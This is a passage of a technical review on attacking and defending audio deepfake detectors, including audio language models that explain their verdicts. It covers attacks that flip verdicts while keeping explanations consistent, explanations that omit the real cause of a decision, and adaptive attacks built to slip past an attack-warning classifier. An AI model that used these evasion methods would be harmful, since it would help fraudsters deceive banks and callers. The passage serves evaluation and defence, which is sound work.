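The explanations may not have caused the whole change either. Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report repeated runs. *DeepFense* shows how to separate these influences for conventional detectors. El Kheir and colleagues combined four encoders, four classifiers and six training sets into 96 systems, and trained each system three times with different random seeds. Average equal error rates ranged from 25.5% to 33.6% across encoders, but only from 30.3% to 31.1% across classifiers. They ranged from 22.3% to 50.8% across training sets, though the highest rate falls to 31.0% if one set that left detectors no better than guessing is excluded. Training data therefore mattered at least as much as the encoder.

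A similar experiment with audio language models could train each of the five on both sets of explanations, three times per set, and attack all 30 detectors with the same voices. If Qwen2-Audio came first in nearly every run, buyers would have good reason to prefer it. On current evidence, they should test the exact trained version on offer, because another version of the same model may behave quite differently.

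## Checking the model's explanation under attack

An attack can make a model's explanation wrong as well as its verdict. If a model calls a cloned voice real and adds that the caller breathes naturally, a fraud investigator may trust the wrong verdict more than if the model had given only a score. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared their five models' explanations before and after the attacks. Their main scores measure whether an explanation agrees with the verdict, but an explanation that agrees can still be false, and even a true one may not have influenced the verdict.

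### Perception, coherence and dissonance

In reasoning mode, the models describe six aspects of speech, from prosody to recording quality. Nguyen and colleagues define three scores for each aspect.

Perception is a model's accuracy on factual questions about sound, such as whether a speaker pauses. For D recordings with Q questions each,

perception = correct answers / (D × Q).

Coherence measures how often an observation supports the model's own verdict, right or wrong. Let Eᵢ be 1 if the observation about recording i supports the verdict and 0 if it does not. Over N recordings,

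coherence = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N.

Dissonance measures how often an observation contradicts a wrong verdict. If the model misjudged W recordings,

dissonance = (sum of 1 − Eᵢ over those W recordings) / W.

The shift in a score is its value after the attack minus its value before.

Labelling every observation by hand would take too long, so the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, to do it. Its F1 score was 95.19% on 100 explanations the researchers had labelled themselves. That is accurate enough to detect shifts of ten or twenty points, but a dissonance of 4% or 5% could be mostly labelling errors.

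### An example with a wrong verdict

Suppose a cloned voice asks a bank to change a customer's phone number, and the model calls the recording real. It gives six observations:

| Aspect | Observation | Supports | True of the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody | The pitch is flat | Fake | Yes |
| Disfluency | The speaker says "um" twice | Real | No |
| Speed | The pace is moderate | Real | Yes |
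| Speaking style | The accent is consistent | Real | Yes |
| Liveliness | There is no audible breathing | Fake | Yes |
| Quality | There is faint traffic noise | Real | No |

Four of the six observations support "real", so coherence for this recording is 67%. The verdict is wrong and the other two observations contradict it, so dissonance is 33%.

If an attack makes the model report a lively pitch and audible breathing instead, coherence rises to 100% and dissonance falls to zero, although only two of the six observations are now true. The perception score stays the same because it comes from separate questions about other recordings.

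### How the attacks changed the scores

The table gives average scores before and after the attacks for the four models in the first version of Nguyen and Le's study. The figures for altered sound are averages over the three signal-level recipes, and those for reworded speech are averages over the four Kokoro voices.

| Model | Coherence, altered sound | Coherence, reworded speech | Dissonance, altered sound | Dissonance, reworded speech |
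|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2% → 78.0% | 87.9% → 80.6% | 46.0% → 29.2% | 2.8% → 9.6% |
| granite-speech | 88.0% → 73.4% | 85.4% → 67.0% | 17.2% → 27.8% | 22.1% → 9.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 88.6% → 75.5% | 89.5% → 69.0% | 16.7% → 36.1% | 34.5% → 33.4% |
| gemma-3n | 70.6% → 43.2% | 64.0% → 86.9% | 83.4% → 67.9% | 12.6% → 11.2% |

The revised version added Audio-Flamingo-3. Across all five models, signal-level perturbations cut coherence by an average of 14.2 points, while rewording cut it by only 3.9. The average for rewording is misleading because the results ranged from a 20.5-point loss for Phi-4-multimodal to a 22.9-point gain for gemma-3n. Phi-4-multimodal and granite-speech lost more coherence from rewording than from signal-level perturbations.

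Under signal-level perturbations, dissonance rose in granite-speech, Phi-4-multimodal and Audio-Flamingo-3 and fell in the other two models. Under rewording, dissonance fell by an average of 4.03 points according to the text of the revised paper, but the figures for the individual models average to a fall of about 1.9 points. Some of these figures are also based on very few recordings. Qwen2-Audio misjudged less than 2% of the unaltered Kokoro fakes, so its starting dissonance of 2.8% is based on only a few errors.

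The attacks reduced coherence about equally for all six aspects. Averaged over both kinds of attack and the four original models, the fall ranged from 8.4 points for speaking style to 11.5 for disfluency. If the models judged each aspect separately, we might expect noise to affect comments on recording quality much more than comments on speed, though averaging over all the attacks could hide such differences.

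The uniform pattern may also come from the training text. In the published example for a fake recording, four of the six paragraphs end with the same sentence, stating that a voice synthesiser probably generated the speech. A model trained on such text could appear coherent by repeating its conclusion under each heading, regardless of the audio.

### Why gemma-3n became more coherent

Nguyen and Le interpret gemma-3n's higher coherence under rewording as a sign that the attack makes it invent a consistent but false justification. The published figures allow a simpler explanation. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the coherence of its explanations when the verdict is right, and d its dissonance. Then

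coherence = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − d).

Before any attack, gemma-3n had an accuracy of 54.4%, a coherence of 50.0% and a dissonance of 4.3% with the American female voice. Solving for c gives about 12%, which means that even when the model correctly answered "fake", only about one in eight of its observations supported that answer. Most of its observations described natural speech.

After the attack, every verdict for this voice was "real". Coherence rose to 95.3% as the verdicts shifted toward the content already in the explanations, while dissonance barely changed, at 4.7%.

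The same calculation works for the other voices. If rewording had only increased the number of wrong verdicts, without changing c or d, gemma-3n's average coherence would have risen by about 21 points. It rose by 22.9. Under signal-level perturbations, more wrong verdicts alone would have lowered its coherence by about 26 points, and it fell by 27.4. Neither result requires a change in how the model explains itself. These estimates assume that the scores cover all tested recordings and that any verdict wrong before the attack stayed wrong.

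With three of the four voices, Phi-4-multimodal's explanations, by contrast, got worse after rewording. The share of observations supporting a correct verdict fell from about 92% to about 72%. With the fourth voice, too few verdicts were still correct for a reliable estimate.

Some of the published figures don't fit the formula. With the American male voice, nearly all of granite-speech's verdicts were wrong after rewording, so coherence and dissonance should add up to about 100%, but the published values, 68.5% and 10.3%, add up to 78.8%. Some observations may have been missing or may have supported neither verdict.

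### Is dissonance a warning?

Nguyen and Le call dissonance a "silent alarm" because the explanation may still point to the truth when the verdict is wrong. They found more dissonance under signal-level perturbations than under rewording (p < 0.001), but the two tests contain different kinds of error. The rewording test used only fakes, so every error was a fake accepted as real. The signal-level test also included real speech, so a contradiction there may mean that the model called a person's voice fake while describing it as natural, which would help a wrongly rejected caller but would not reveal a fraudster.

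An operator also cannot observe dissonance, because calculating it requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. The operator can see only whether an explanation contradicts its verdict, which is a useful warning only if contradictions are more common with wrong verdicts than with right ones. This was true for Phi-4-multimodal under noise, where 41% of observations contradicted the verdict when it was wrong, compared with about 14% when it was right. For Qwen2-Audio and reworded speech in the American female voice, the figures were 9.6% and about 24%, so a contradiction made the verdict more likely to be correct.

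Nguyen and Le also report a strong negative correlation between coherence and dissonance (−0.79) and interpret it as a trade-off between logical explanations and warnings. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because coherence is 100% minus dissonance when nearly every verdict is wrong.

### Does writing an analysis protect the verdict?

Across the five models, the average success rate of signal-level attacks was 33.6% in direct mode and 47.4% in reasoning mode, so reasoning made the models more vulnerable to altered sound on average. The average success rate of rewording attacks was ten percentage points lower in reasoning mode, but that difference was not statistically significant and disappears when every initially correct verdict counts equally.

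The averages for rewording hide large differences between models. To explain them, Nguyen and Le proposed in the first version that reasoning is a "shield" for models that perceive sound well and a "tax" on the others. They put Qwen2-Audio and granite-speech in the shield group, and Phi-4-multimodal and gemma-3n in the tax group.

The perception test used 100 altered recordings from ASVspoof 2019. Gemini wrote yes-or-no questions about them, and three commercial models voted on the correct answers. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio scored above 80% on prosody, speed and disfluency. All the models did poorly on liveliness.

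This test was weak evidence for the theory. No one checked the recordings to establish the correct answers. One of the published questions on prosody was whether the audio sounded like a natural human recording, which is close to asking whether it was fake. Training a model to detect fakes could therefore raise its perception score without improving its perception of pitch or rhythm.

Nguyen and Le report a significant protective effect for the shield group as a whole (p = 0.0027), but they appear to have grouped the models by whether reasoning lowered their attack success rates. If so, the grouping itself would partly account for the significant result. Reasoning also protected the group only against rewording, and it made both models more vulnerable to signal-level perturbations.

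For the revised version, Nguyen and colleagues built a larger perception test from two existing benchmarks, MMSU and MMAU-Pro, with 2,621 clips and answers from expert annotators. Qwen2-Audio before fine-tuning had the highest average score, 49.4%. By this measure, training the model to write forensic explanations evidently did not improve its perception of sound, contrary to the first version's findings.

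The revised study also found no significant link between perception and attack success. That result removes the main support for the shield theory but does not disprove it. If each model counts as one observation, a correlation over five models must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The new test also includes skills with little obvious relevance to detection, such as telling similar-sounding words apart.

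Another possibility is that putting sound into words loses information. Nguyen and Le compare the models' errors to verbal overshadowing, a psychological finding that describing something can make people worse at recognising it. To test this, researchers could train a model to write an equally long text that does not assess the voice, such as a summary of what the speaker said, before giving its verdict. If this did as much harm as describing the voice, the description would not be the cause, and a more likely explanation would be writing a long text first or training on one.

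### Are the observations true?

Two benchmarks test the explanations that audio language models generate about fake speech. Both measure how reliable the explanations are without an attack, and neither includes models fine-tuned on its task.

*SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured 35 acoustic features in recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 and found the range of values for each feature that best separated fake from real speech. It then asked six models to give a verdict, choose the strongest sign of synthesis from a list, choose the measured value of a suspicious feature, and explain the verdict in their own words.

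The models chose the right sign 11.8% to 24.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the right value 9.7% to 25.8% of the time. Their written explanations still scored 83% to 85% for similarity to a reference explanation.

That similarity score, called BERTScore, uses a neural network to compare the wording of two texts, and it is a poor measure of whether the explanation is right. When Wan and colleagues gave four of the models hints that included the correct evidence, a separate language model rated their explanations as better supported, by 0.6 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale, but the BERTScore changed by less than one percentage point. A buyer should therefore not treat a high text-similarity score as proof that a detector's explanations are accurate.

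The multiple-choice questions may understate what the models can detect, because 20 of the 35 features are cepstral coefficients, numbers that summarise the shape of the sound's spectrum. A listener could notice that a voice sounds metallic without knowing which coefficient is unusual, and a model might also detect the metallic sound without identifying the coefficient.

*TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang et al., 2025) used human judgments instead. At least three annotators compared each fake with its real counterpart and marked audible faults, such as hiss, buzz, clipping or unnatural prosody. The table shows how six models performed when asked for both a verdict and an explanation. An "unsupported" fault is one the model mentioned but the annotators had not marked.

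| Model | Correct verdicts | Marked faults that the model mentioned | Unsupported faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 57% | 5% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 55% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 41% | 37% | 53% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39% | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 38% | 24% | 64% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 37% | 2% | 96% |

SALMONN's verdicts were the most accurate, but it almost never mentioned the right faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave by far the best explanations, but its verdicts were about as accurate as guessing. How well a model explains its verdicts is therefore a poor guide to how accurate they are, at least when the model hasn't been trained for the task.

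The last column overstates how often the models invented faults, because Jiang-Lin and colleagues gave the maximum penalty of 100% to any answer that mentioned no faults or called a fake recording real. SALMONN's 92% could therefore come mostly from vague explanations.

Another result in *TriDF* shows how a model that always gives the same answer can seem to detect faults in audio. On true-or-false questions about faults such as hiss and buzz, Phi-4-multimodal scored 68.5% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 67.9%. On questions about unnatural prosody, they scored 5.5% and 6.9%. Jiang-Lin and colleagues conclude that such models detect simple sound faults better than odd intonation. But a model that always denied hearing a fault would show the same pattern if about a third of the fakes had each sound fault and nearly all had unnatural prosody. Reporting separate accuracies for faults that are present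 and absent would distinguish between these explanations.

Checking is easier if the model makes specific claims. Xiao and Dang argue that free-text explanations cannot serve as evidence, particularly when another model wrote the training examples. Their model, VeriSpoof, fills in fixed fields, and its training compares each field with a value computed from the same audio. If it reports a certain noise level, an assessor can check the statement by measuring the noise. After an attack, the assessor could repeat the measurements to find which statements had become false. A correct noise level would still not prove that the verdict was right.

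### Did the explanation affect the verdict?

A model could reach its verdict from one property of the sound and then write about others. The explanation might be true and support the verdict, but altering or removing it would not change the verdict. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests for this in text models. Researchers can ask for an answer without the reasoning, insert an error into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after an important error or with filler, the model probably did not need the reasoning. Rephrasing should not change the answer, since it keeps the meaning.

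Xiao and Dang effectively ran the first of these tests when they compared VeriSpoof's immediate verdicts with those it gave after an analysis. The analysis greatly improved accuracy on partly edited recordings but rarely changed the verdict on familiar, fully synthetic ones. How much a model depends on its analysis can therefore vary with the type of fake.

Wan and colleagues showed that false written evidence can mislead an audio language model even when it also receives the sound. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni a list of each recording's acoustic measurements and how far each measurement was from the values typical of real speech. For 200 recordings from each of two datasets, they then replaced the list with one from a different recording while keeping the sound the same. This raised the equal error rate by 30.3 points on ASVspoof 2019 and 18.1 points on ASVspoof 2021, compared with using the correct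 list.

Correct evidence helped less reliably. Compared with no list, it lowered the equal error rate by 11.1 points on one dataset and raised it by 9.0 on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a larger test on ASVspoof 2019, a simple score based on the measurements alone had an equal error rate of 17.7%, compared with 24.5% for the language model given the measurements. The measurements came from outside the model, so these experiments do not show that a model relies as much on observations it writes itself.

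*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) shows that a model's explanation can omit the property that changed its decision. Huo, Mehta and colleagues tested six audio language models that rate how good or natural speech sounds. The models do not detect fakes, but most write reasons for their judgments. The researchers changed one property of a recording at a time, so they knew what had caused any consistent change in preference.

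When a clip was made six decibels louder, all five models that could compare two clips tended to prefer the louder one. The explanations from one of these models, UniSRM, never used the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and under 1% used technical terms such as "level" or "decibel". Every explanation used general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality".

Silence had a much larger effect on UniSRM. A clip with an extra second of silence at each end won only 6.9% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win. Only about 1% of the explanations mentioned the silence. Explanations mentioned repeated speech more often, but still only 6% to 28% of the time for the four models with published rates.

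Huo and colleagues counted words, so they could have missed an indirect description of the change. Their results also do not show that the explanations were false. A clip may well have natural prosody, but someone who reads only about its prosody would not learn that the model preferred the clip because it was louder.

In one example, a person read the same sentence in a neutral voice and a sad one. The judge model SpeechJudge-GRM scored the neutral recording 9 out of 10 for naturalness and the sad one 2. Its explanation mentioned the sad version's slow pace and flat intonation, then described the voice as highly artificial and robotic. Some of these observations were accurate, but the conclusion was wrong because the model treated signs of sadness as signs of synthetic speech. A detector that made the same mistake could reject a distressed caller to a bank and give the bank a convincing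 explanation.

The evidence that explanations influence answers is stronger for general questions about audio. Huo and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Mousavi and colleagues altered models' written reasoning and found that the final answers often depended on it. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained detectors under attack. Coherence scores cannot show whether it does, because a model that decides first and then writes matching reasons would be just as coherent as one that reasons before deciding.

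An assessor with control over an open model could test this by combining sounds and explanations. The assessor would save the model's analysis of a recording before and after an attack, then insert each analysis into the model's answer and let it write only the verdict:

| | Original analysis | Analysis after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original sound | Usual verdict | Does the new text change the verdict? |
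| Attacked sound | Does the old text restore the verdict? | Verdict under attack |

If changing the model's written explanation changes its verdict while the audio stays the same, the attack works at least partly through the explanation. If the verdict changes only when the audio does, correcting the explanation will not correct the verdict.

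## Choosing and testing defences

Developers can train a detector to handle altered speech, move its threshold, process recordings before it classifies them, give it more acoustic evidence, or add a second system that detects attacks. Each option has a drawback, usually extra computing or more errors on unaltered speech. Most of the effects were measured on conventional detectors, and few of the tests involve an attacker who knows about the defence.

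### Training on altered speech

Wu and colleagues trained CLAD by contrastive learning. The method makes altered versions of each recording and trains the encoder to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different recordings apart. CLAD accepted at most 1.63% of fakes as genuine under any single alteration. It seems to lose little accuracy on unaltered recordings, where its equal error rate is only slightly higher than AASIST's.

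This protection does not extend to new wording, which flipped about half of CLAD's correct verdicts in the TAPAS tests by Nguyen and colleagues. A reworded fake is a new recording rather than an altered version of an old one, so CLAD's training did not teach it to represent the two alike. Developers could also train on pairs of different sentences from the same synthetic voice, which might help because detectors that represented a voice consistently were harder to fool with new words.

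In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly computes changes meant to fool the current version of the detector, instead of using preset ones, and trains it to classify the altered recordings correctly. In an early study, Kawa and colleagues did this with LCNN, a small conventional detector. They trained more often on whichever kind of attack the detector currently handled worst, but reserved part of the training for unaltered recordings. The table gives equal error rates, averaged over three kinds of attack at three strengths.

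| Test | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| White-box attacks | 78.7% | 12.5% |
| Attacks computed on SpecRNet | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Attacks computed on RawNet3 | 5.7% | 9.6% |

The training greatly reduced errors under white-box attack but nearly quadrupled them on unaltered recordings. Attacks computed on RawNet3 had barely worked before the training, so in that case it did more harm than good. An operator who can keep the detector's parameters secret would gain little from this defence. Kawa and colleagues tested with the same kinds of attack they used in training, so protection against other kinds could be weaker.

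Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by attacking only part of the sound during training. Their detector uses Whisper's encoder and decoder and outputs a single token for "genuine" or "spoofing". It resembles an audio language model in direct mode, but it does not answer questions. If M is the recording's spectrogram, y the correct label and F the detector, the training minimises

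L(F(M), y) + L(F(M + δ), y),

where L is the detector's loss (a measure of its error) and δ is a small change computed to make the second term as large as possible. The change affects only frequencies from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz, where many synthesisers leave artefacts. This should discourage the detector from depending on fragile traces there.

This training lowered the equal error rate from 1.19% to 0.91% on fakes from commercial synthesisers that were absent from the training data. With the recordings' speed and volume altered and noise added, it lowered the rate from 3.57% to 2.44%. Training took about 115% longer for the larger of two versions, but the detector needs no extra computation when in use.

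Cui and colleagues then attacked a version of the detector that also had a new module for selecting features. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew which band the training had protected and changed only the frequencies below 4,000 hertz.

| Attack | Equal error rate, original detector | Equal error rate, defended detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| C&W | 15.85% | 5.24% |
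| Adaptive PGD | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The defended detector was clearly more resistant, but the table does not show how much of the gain came from adversarial training and how much from the new module. The adaptive attack was also allowed to change the audio two and a half times as much as the ordinary PGD attack. This probably explains much of its greater success, because the original detector also did far worse under the adaptive attack, even though it has no protected band for the attack to avoid. A more demanding test would allow the larger change at all frequencies, since an attacker has no reason to stay below 4,000 hertz if changing both lower and higher frequencies works better.

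The same study compared adversarial training with ordinary training on noise, speed and volume changes. The ordinary training raised the equal error rate from 1.19% to 2.33% on unaltered recordings and from 3.57% to 4.68% on altered ones. Surprisingly, the detector got worse at handling the alterations it had trained on. The Amphion Team found the opposite with Teffic-Audio, where similar training brought the largest improvement. The effect evidently depends on the model, the data and how the developer applies the alterations, so it needs measuring each time.

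Resemble AI retrains its commercial detector on the failures that its Proteus search finds. Müller and colleagues apply the harmful combinations of alterations to both real and fake training recordings, so that the detector doesn't learn, for example, that echo followed by compression always means "fake". They then repeat the search on the retrained detector, which is better than replaying old failures because it can find weaknesses that the retraining created. But they report no figures from before and after retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining helps or whether it reduces accuracy on unaltered recordings.

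### Retraining on matched transcripts

In TAPAS, Nguyen and colleagues suspected that detectors were vulnerable to rewording because the real and fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019 contain different sentences. To test this, they kept only recordings whose transcripts appeared in both classes. This nearly removed the difference in average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is. The averages had been 160.7 for fakes and 133.2 for real speech, and afterwards were 128.6 and 127.1. They then trained two conventional detectors from scratch and attacked them with the Kokoro synthesiser's British male voice.

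| Detector | Attack success rate, original training | Attack success rate, matched transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 | 58.1% (34.8% to 77.0%) | 36.1% |
| RawNet-2 | 1.1% (0.1% to 3.2%) | 47.2% |

The figures for the original training are averages over four ways of choosing substitute words, with the range in brackets. The paper does not state which method produced the figures for matched transcripts. AASIST-2 did not improve if it was the mildest of the four, but the attack's success rate fell by more than half if it was TextFooler. RawNet-2 became much easier to attack whichever method the team used.

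The training set shrank from about 25,000 recordings to 4,400 when the transcripts were matched, so the experiment does not show that matching harmed RawNet-2. A fair control would train both detectors on 4,400 recordings chosen at random from the original set. The experiment does show that removing this difference in wording was not enough to stop the attack. Both retrained detectors caught about 99% of the fakes before rewording, but the paper does not report how much real speech they wrongly flagged as fake.

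### Why a new threshold does not restore performance

An operator might respond to rewording that makes fakes look more real by raising the score needed to accept speech as real, but a higher threshold can also reject more real speech. In the TAPAS results for AASIST-2 and Kokoro fakes, the equal error rate before the attack was 32.7% at a threshold of −3.63, so the detector already rejected about a third of real speech. Rewording raised the median score of the fakes from −4.31 to −2.48, so more than half of them would pass the old threshold.

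Moving the threshold to −2.45 makes the two error rates equal again, but at 42.9%. A higher threshold would catch more fakes and reject even more real speech, while a lower one would do the reverse. At every possible threshold, at least one of the two error rates is therefore 42.9% or more, when guessing would give 50%. The equal error rate already allows for the best adjustment of this kind, so an increase means that the scores of real and fake speech overlap more. (The published median suggests that nearly half of the reworded fakes would pass the new threshold, so the figures do not agree exactly.)

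Nguyen and colleagues also cite their simulated scam call, in which a commercial detector gave the reworded lines up to a 90.3% chance of being real. This is weaker evidence about thresholds because the example doesn't include real callers' scores. If nearly all real callers scored above 95%, a threshold of 95% would stop the scam and still accept nearly all of them.

A new threshold can help when the scores have all shifted but still separate real from fake speech, as happened with VeriSpoof-Plus on Russian audiobooks. The operator should report both error rates so that a detector biased towards "fake", like API-B, does not look robust.

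### Compressing recordings before detection

An operator can compress every recording with a codec before it reaches the detector, which may erase faint changes that an attacker computed to fool it. An attacker who expects this can account for the compression when computing the changes, as CodecAttack does. Compression also preserves the words, so it offers no obvious protection against a reworded script.

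Compressing speech before detection can greatly reduce the accuracy of a detector that did not train on compressed speech. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed test recordings from WaveFake, half of them real. Across four conventional detectors, accuracy was between 64% and 69% after Opus compression, between 55% and 61% after the neural codec EnCodec, and 97% or 98% after MP3 compression. They treated compression as damage rather than as a defence, so these figures do not measure how many attacks it would stop.

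Anyone considering a codec as a defence should retrain the detector on real and fake speech passed through the same codec. They should then test it on unaltered recordings, because a codec can remove traces of synthesis along with the attacker's change.

### Better evidence for audio language models

Several projects try to make audio language models rely more on sound and less on meaning. They report better accuracy or more useful explanations, and often describe these results as "robust". But accuracy on unfamiliar recordings is different from resistance to an attacker, who looks for the recordings that the detector handles worst.

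The most accurate model on a standard benchmark may not be the best at catching reworded fakes. In direct mode, gemma-3n was by far the most accurate of the five *SARA* models on In-the-Wild, but Phi-4-multimodal caught more of the reworded fakes. Its tendency to call unfamiliar speech fake may have helped it.

The spectrogram image that Guo and colleagues supplied with the recording takes little extra computation because it adds relatively few tokens to the input. Its benefit did not carry over to ASVspoof 2021, where accuracy barely changed and F1 fell from 74.3% to 73.4%. A different kind of spectrogram raised accuracy there from 93.0% to 93.5% and F1 from 74.3% to 76.7%.

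The study did not test the model under attack. The image is not independent evidence, because the software computes it from the same waveform, and anyone who alters the sound also alters the image. The image could also give a white-box attacker a second way to influence the verdict.

In *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) trained SALMONN on explanations for about 41,000 recordings, based on comments from 37 human annotators. They also tried audio grounding, which adds known effects to the training audio, such as noise, gaps or volume changes, and trains the model to base its explanation on what is audible in the recording.

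Grounding made the explanations more varied but did not significantly improve classification. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 92.9% to 93.6%. It rewarded correct verdicts, the required format and explanations that another language model rated highly. A version trained only to give verdicts reached 94.5% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was lower, at 88.6% compared with 89.6%.

Dvirniak and colleagues reported no attack tests, and their models often described fakes from modern synthesisers as genuine. Grounding might still help a model notice that someone has altered a recording. An evaluator could test this by attacking versions of a model trained identically except for grounding.

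Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning*, wanted explanations that cover both the frequencies in a recording and its changes over time. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on machine-written examples, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = r_acc + 0.1 × r_fmt + 0.1 × r_ft.

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct verdict and r_fmt is 1 for the required format. The last term, r_ft, is 1 if the explanation has a section on frequency and a section on time, each with at least one complete sentence, and 0.5 if only one section does. The reward doesn't depend on whether those sentences are true, so a model could get full reward for a correct verdict supported by invented evidence.

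Accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 was 99.75%, compared with 99.04% for the same base model trained only on labels. When Xie and colleagues trained one model on speech, environmental sounds, singing and music, it averaged 90.10% across the four. They deliberately chose relatively clean datasets, so these figures are evidence of better detection under ordinary conditions but not of resistance to attack.

### Letting a language model choose the detectors

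Li and colleagues' system, ROGUE, uses a language model to coordinate conventional detectors. The language model reads information about the file and the scores of any detectors it has already run, rather than judging the sound itself, then chooses another detector or gives a verdict. During training, a second component alters the recordings and gradually uses more of the alterations that cause the most errors. The reward for a correct verdict is smaller if ROGUE uses more computing.

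| System | Average accuracy, 15 alterations | Average accuracy, 8 unaltered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ROGUE | 91% | 95% |
| Same approach without training on alterations | 88% | 92% |
| Wav2Vec2-BERT | 88% | 90% |
| DF_Arena_1B_V1 | 89% | 97% |

ROGUE outperformed Wav2Vec2-BERT, one of the detectors it can call, on both altered and unaltered recordings. It beat the stronger detector DF_Arena_1B_V1 by two points on altered recordings but lost to it by two points on unaltered ones. A buyer who expects mostly ordinary recordings might therefore prefer DF_Arena_1B_V1 alone, which is also simpler to run. A later breakdown gives ROGUE an average of 95% on altered recordings, which is inconsistent with the earlier results.

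The test of ROGUE used the same 15 kinds of alteration as its training, and nobody searched for recordings that would defeat the whole system. ROGUE runs its strongest detectors last and may stop early when its confidence is high, so a fake that gets past the weaker detectors might never reach the stronger ones. An evaluator should therefore attack the complete system as well as each detector in it.

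### Flagging attacks from explanations

In *SARA*, Nguyen and colleagues propose a defence for audio language models in reasoning mode. They trained a classifier to decide whether someone had altered or reworded a recording, using the model's output instead of the sound. Its inputs include whether each part of the model's explanation supports the verdict, the model's scores from the separate perception test, and the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

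The best version flagged 78.48% of attacked recordings (its recall), and 76.72% of its alarms were correct (its precision). These give an F1 score of 77.59%. For comparison, flagging every recording would give an F1 of 66.7% if half the recordings were attacked.

The paper does not report what share of the test recordings were attacked, but a regression in the same study narrows it down. The regression estimates a probability of attack, p, for each recording. For the verdict's probability, it gives a coefficient of 0.5391 and a marginal effect of 0.1229, which is the change in p per unit of that input. If this is an average over the recordings, as is usual, then

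average of p(1 − p) = 0.1229 / 0.5391 = 0.228.

This average cannot exceed s(1 − s), where s is the share of attacked recordings. So s must lie between about 35% and 65%, assuming the classifier's test had the same mix as the regression.

With an even split, the false-alarm rate follows from the precision and recall:

0.7848 × (1 − 0.7672) / 0.7672 = 23.8%.

Now suppose that a bank receives 10,000 calls and 1% of them are attacks:

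| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 78 |
| Not attacked | 9,900 | 2,358 |

Of the 2,436 alarms, only 78, or about 3%, would be correct. Any class balance between 35% and 65% would still put this share between 2% and 6%. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. The classifier could still help a bank decide which calls get a cheap extra check, but the bank could not rely on it alone to block callers.

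The classifier's F1 score was 87.10% on reworded speech and 76.97% on altered sound. The higher score may be misleading because the rewording test contained only fakes. If the classifier's inputs reveal that the detector answered "real", the classifier could score well by treating that answer as a sign of attack. In use, it would then flag genuine callers whom the detector had judged correctly. A test that included real speech would show how often this happens.

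The classifier also transferred badly. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to models trained on explanations from Audio-Flamingo-3 instead of Qwen2-Audio, its F1 fell to 53.65%. If half the recordings were attacked, flagging all of them would score higher. They suggest training the classifier on output from the model it will monitor, but an operator would then need new examples of attacks whenever the detector changed.

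*SARA* does not test an attacker who knows about the classifier. Such an attacker would look for changes that make the verdict wrong but keep the explanation consistent with that verdict. This may not be difficult, since rewording made gemma-3n's explanations more coherent even though the attack was not designed to.

### Running an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack targets the detector and its defence together. Let x be the original speech, a an alteration or rewording, D the detector and W the system that warns of attacks. For a fake, the attacker looks for an a, within agreed limits, such that

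D(a(x)) = "real" and W(a(x)) = "no alarm".

Any compression before detection belongs inside D. For real speech that the attacker wants to discredit, the target verdict is "fake". Evaluators can run the test as follows:

1. Fix the complete system, including the question, mode, threshold, codec and rule for alarms. Measure its errors on unaltered real and fake speech, and count an alarm on a genuine call as an error.
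2. Write down how the defence is supposed to work and what would make it fail. If it protects certain frequencies, attack the others and then all of them. If it checks explanations, search for wrong verdicts with consistent explanations.
3. Run a new search against the defended system. Recordings that fooled the old version mostly test whether the developer fixed known failures.
4. Give the attacker realistic access, then repeat the test with more. A white-box attack should include every part of the defence in its calculation. If one part does not allow this, the evaluator can use an approximation or a search based on queries.
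5. Repeat the final test on voices, sentences and recordings that neither the developer nor the evaluator used while designing the defence or the attack.

The search has to include the alarm. Suppose, for example, that a detector catches 950 of 1,000 unaltered fakes without raising an alarm on any of them.

| Attacker | Verdicts flipped | Of these, alarms raised | Fakes that get through | Attack success rate |
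|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alarm | 400 | 312 | 88 | 9.3% |
| Tries to avoid the alarm | 300 | 60 | 240 | 25.3% |

The second attacker flips fewer verdicts but gets nearly three times as many fakes past the detector. An evaluator who tested only the first attacker would report an attack success rate of 9.3% and greatly overstate the protection.

A low success rate can also mean that the attack was poor. Allowing larger changes should never make the best attack less successful, because the attacker can still choose a small one. In experiments by Kawa and colleagues, doubling the limit for the one-step FGSM attack lowered LCNN's equal error rate from 81.3% to 70.7%. The attack always used the full limit, and the larger change happened to work less well, so the detector had not become more robust. Evaluators should try several limits and more search steps, and keep the most successful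 result for each recording.

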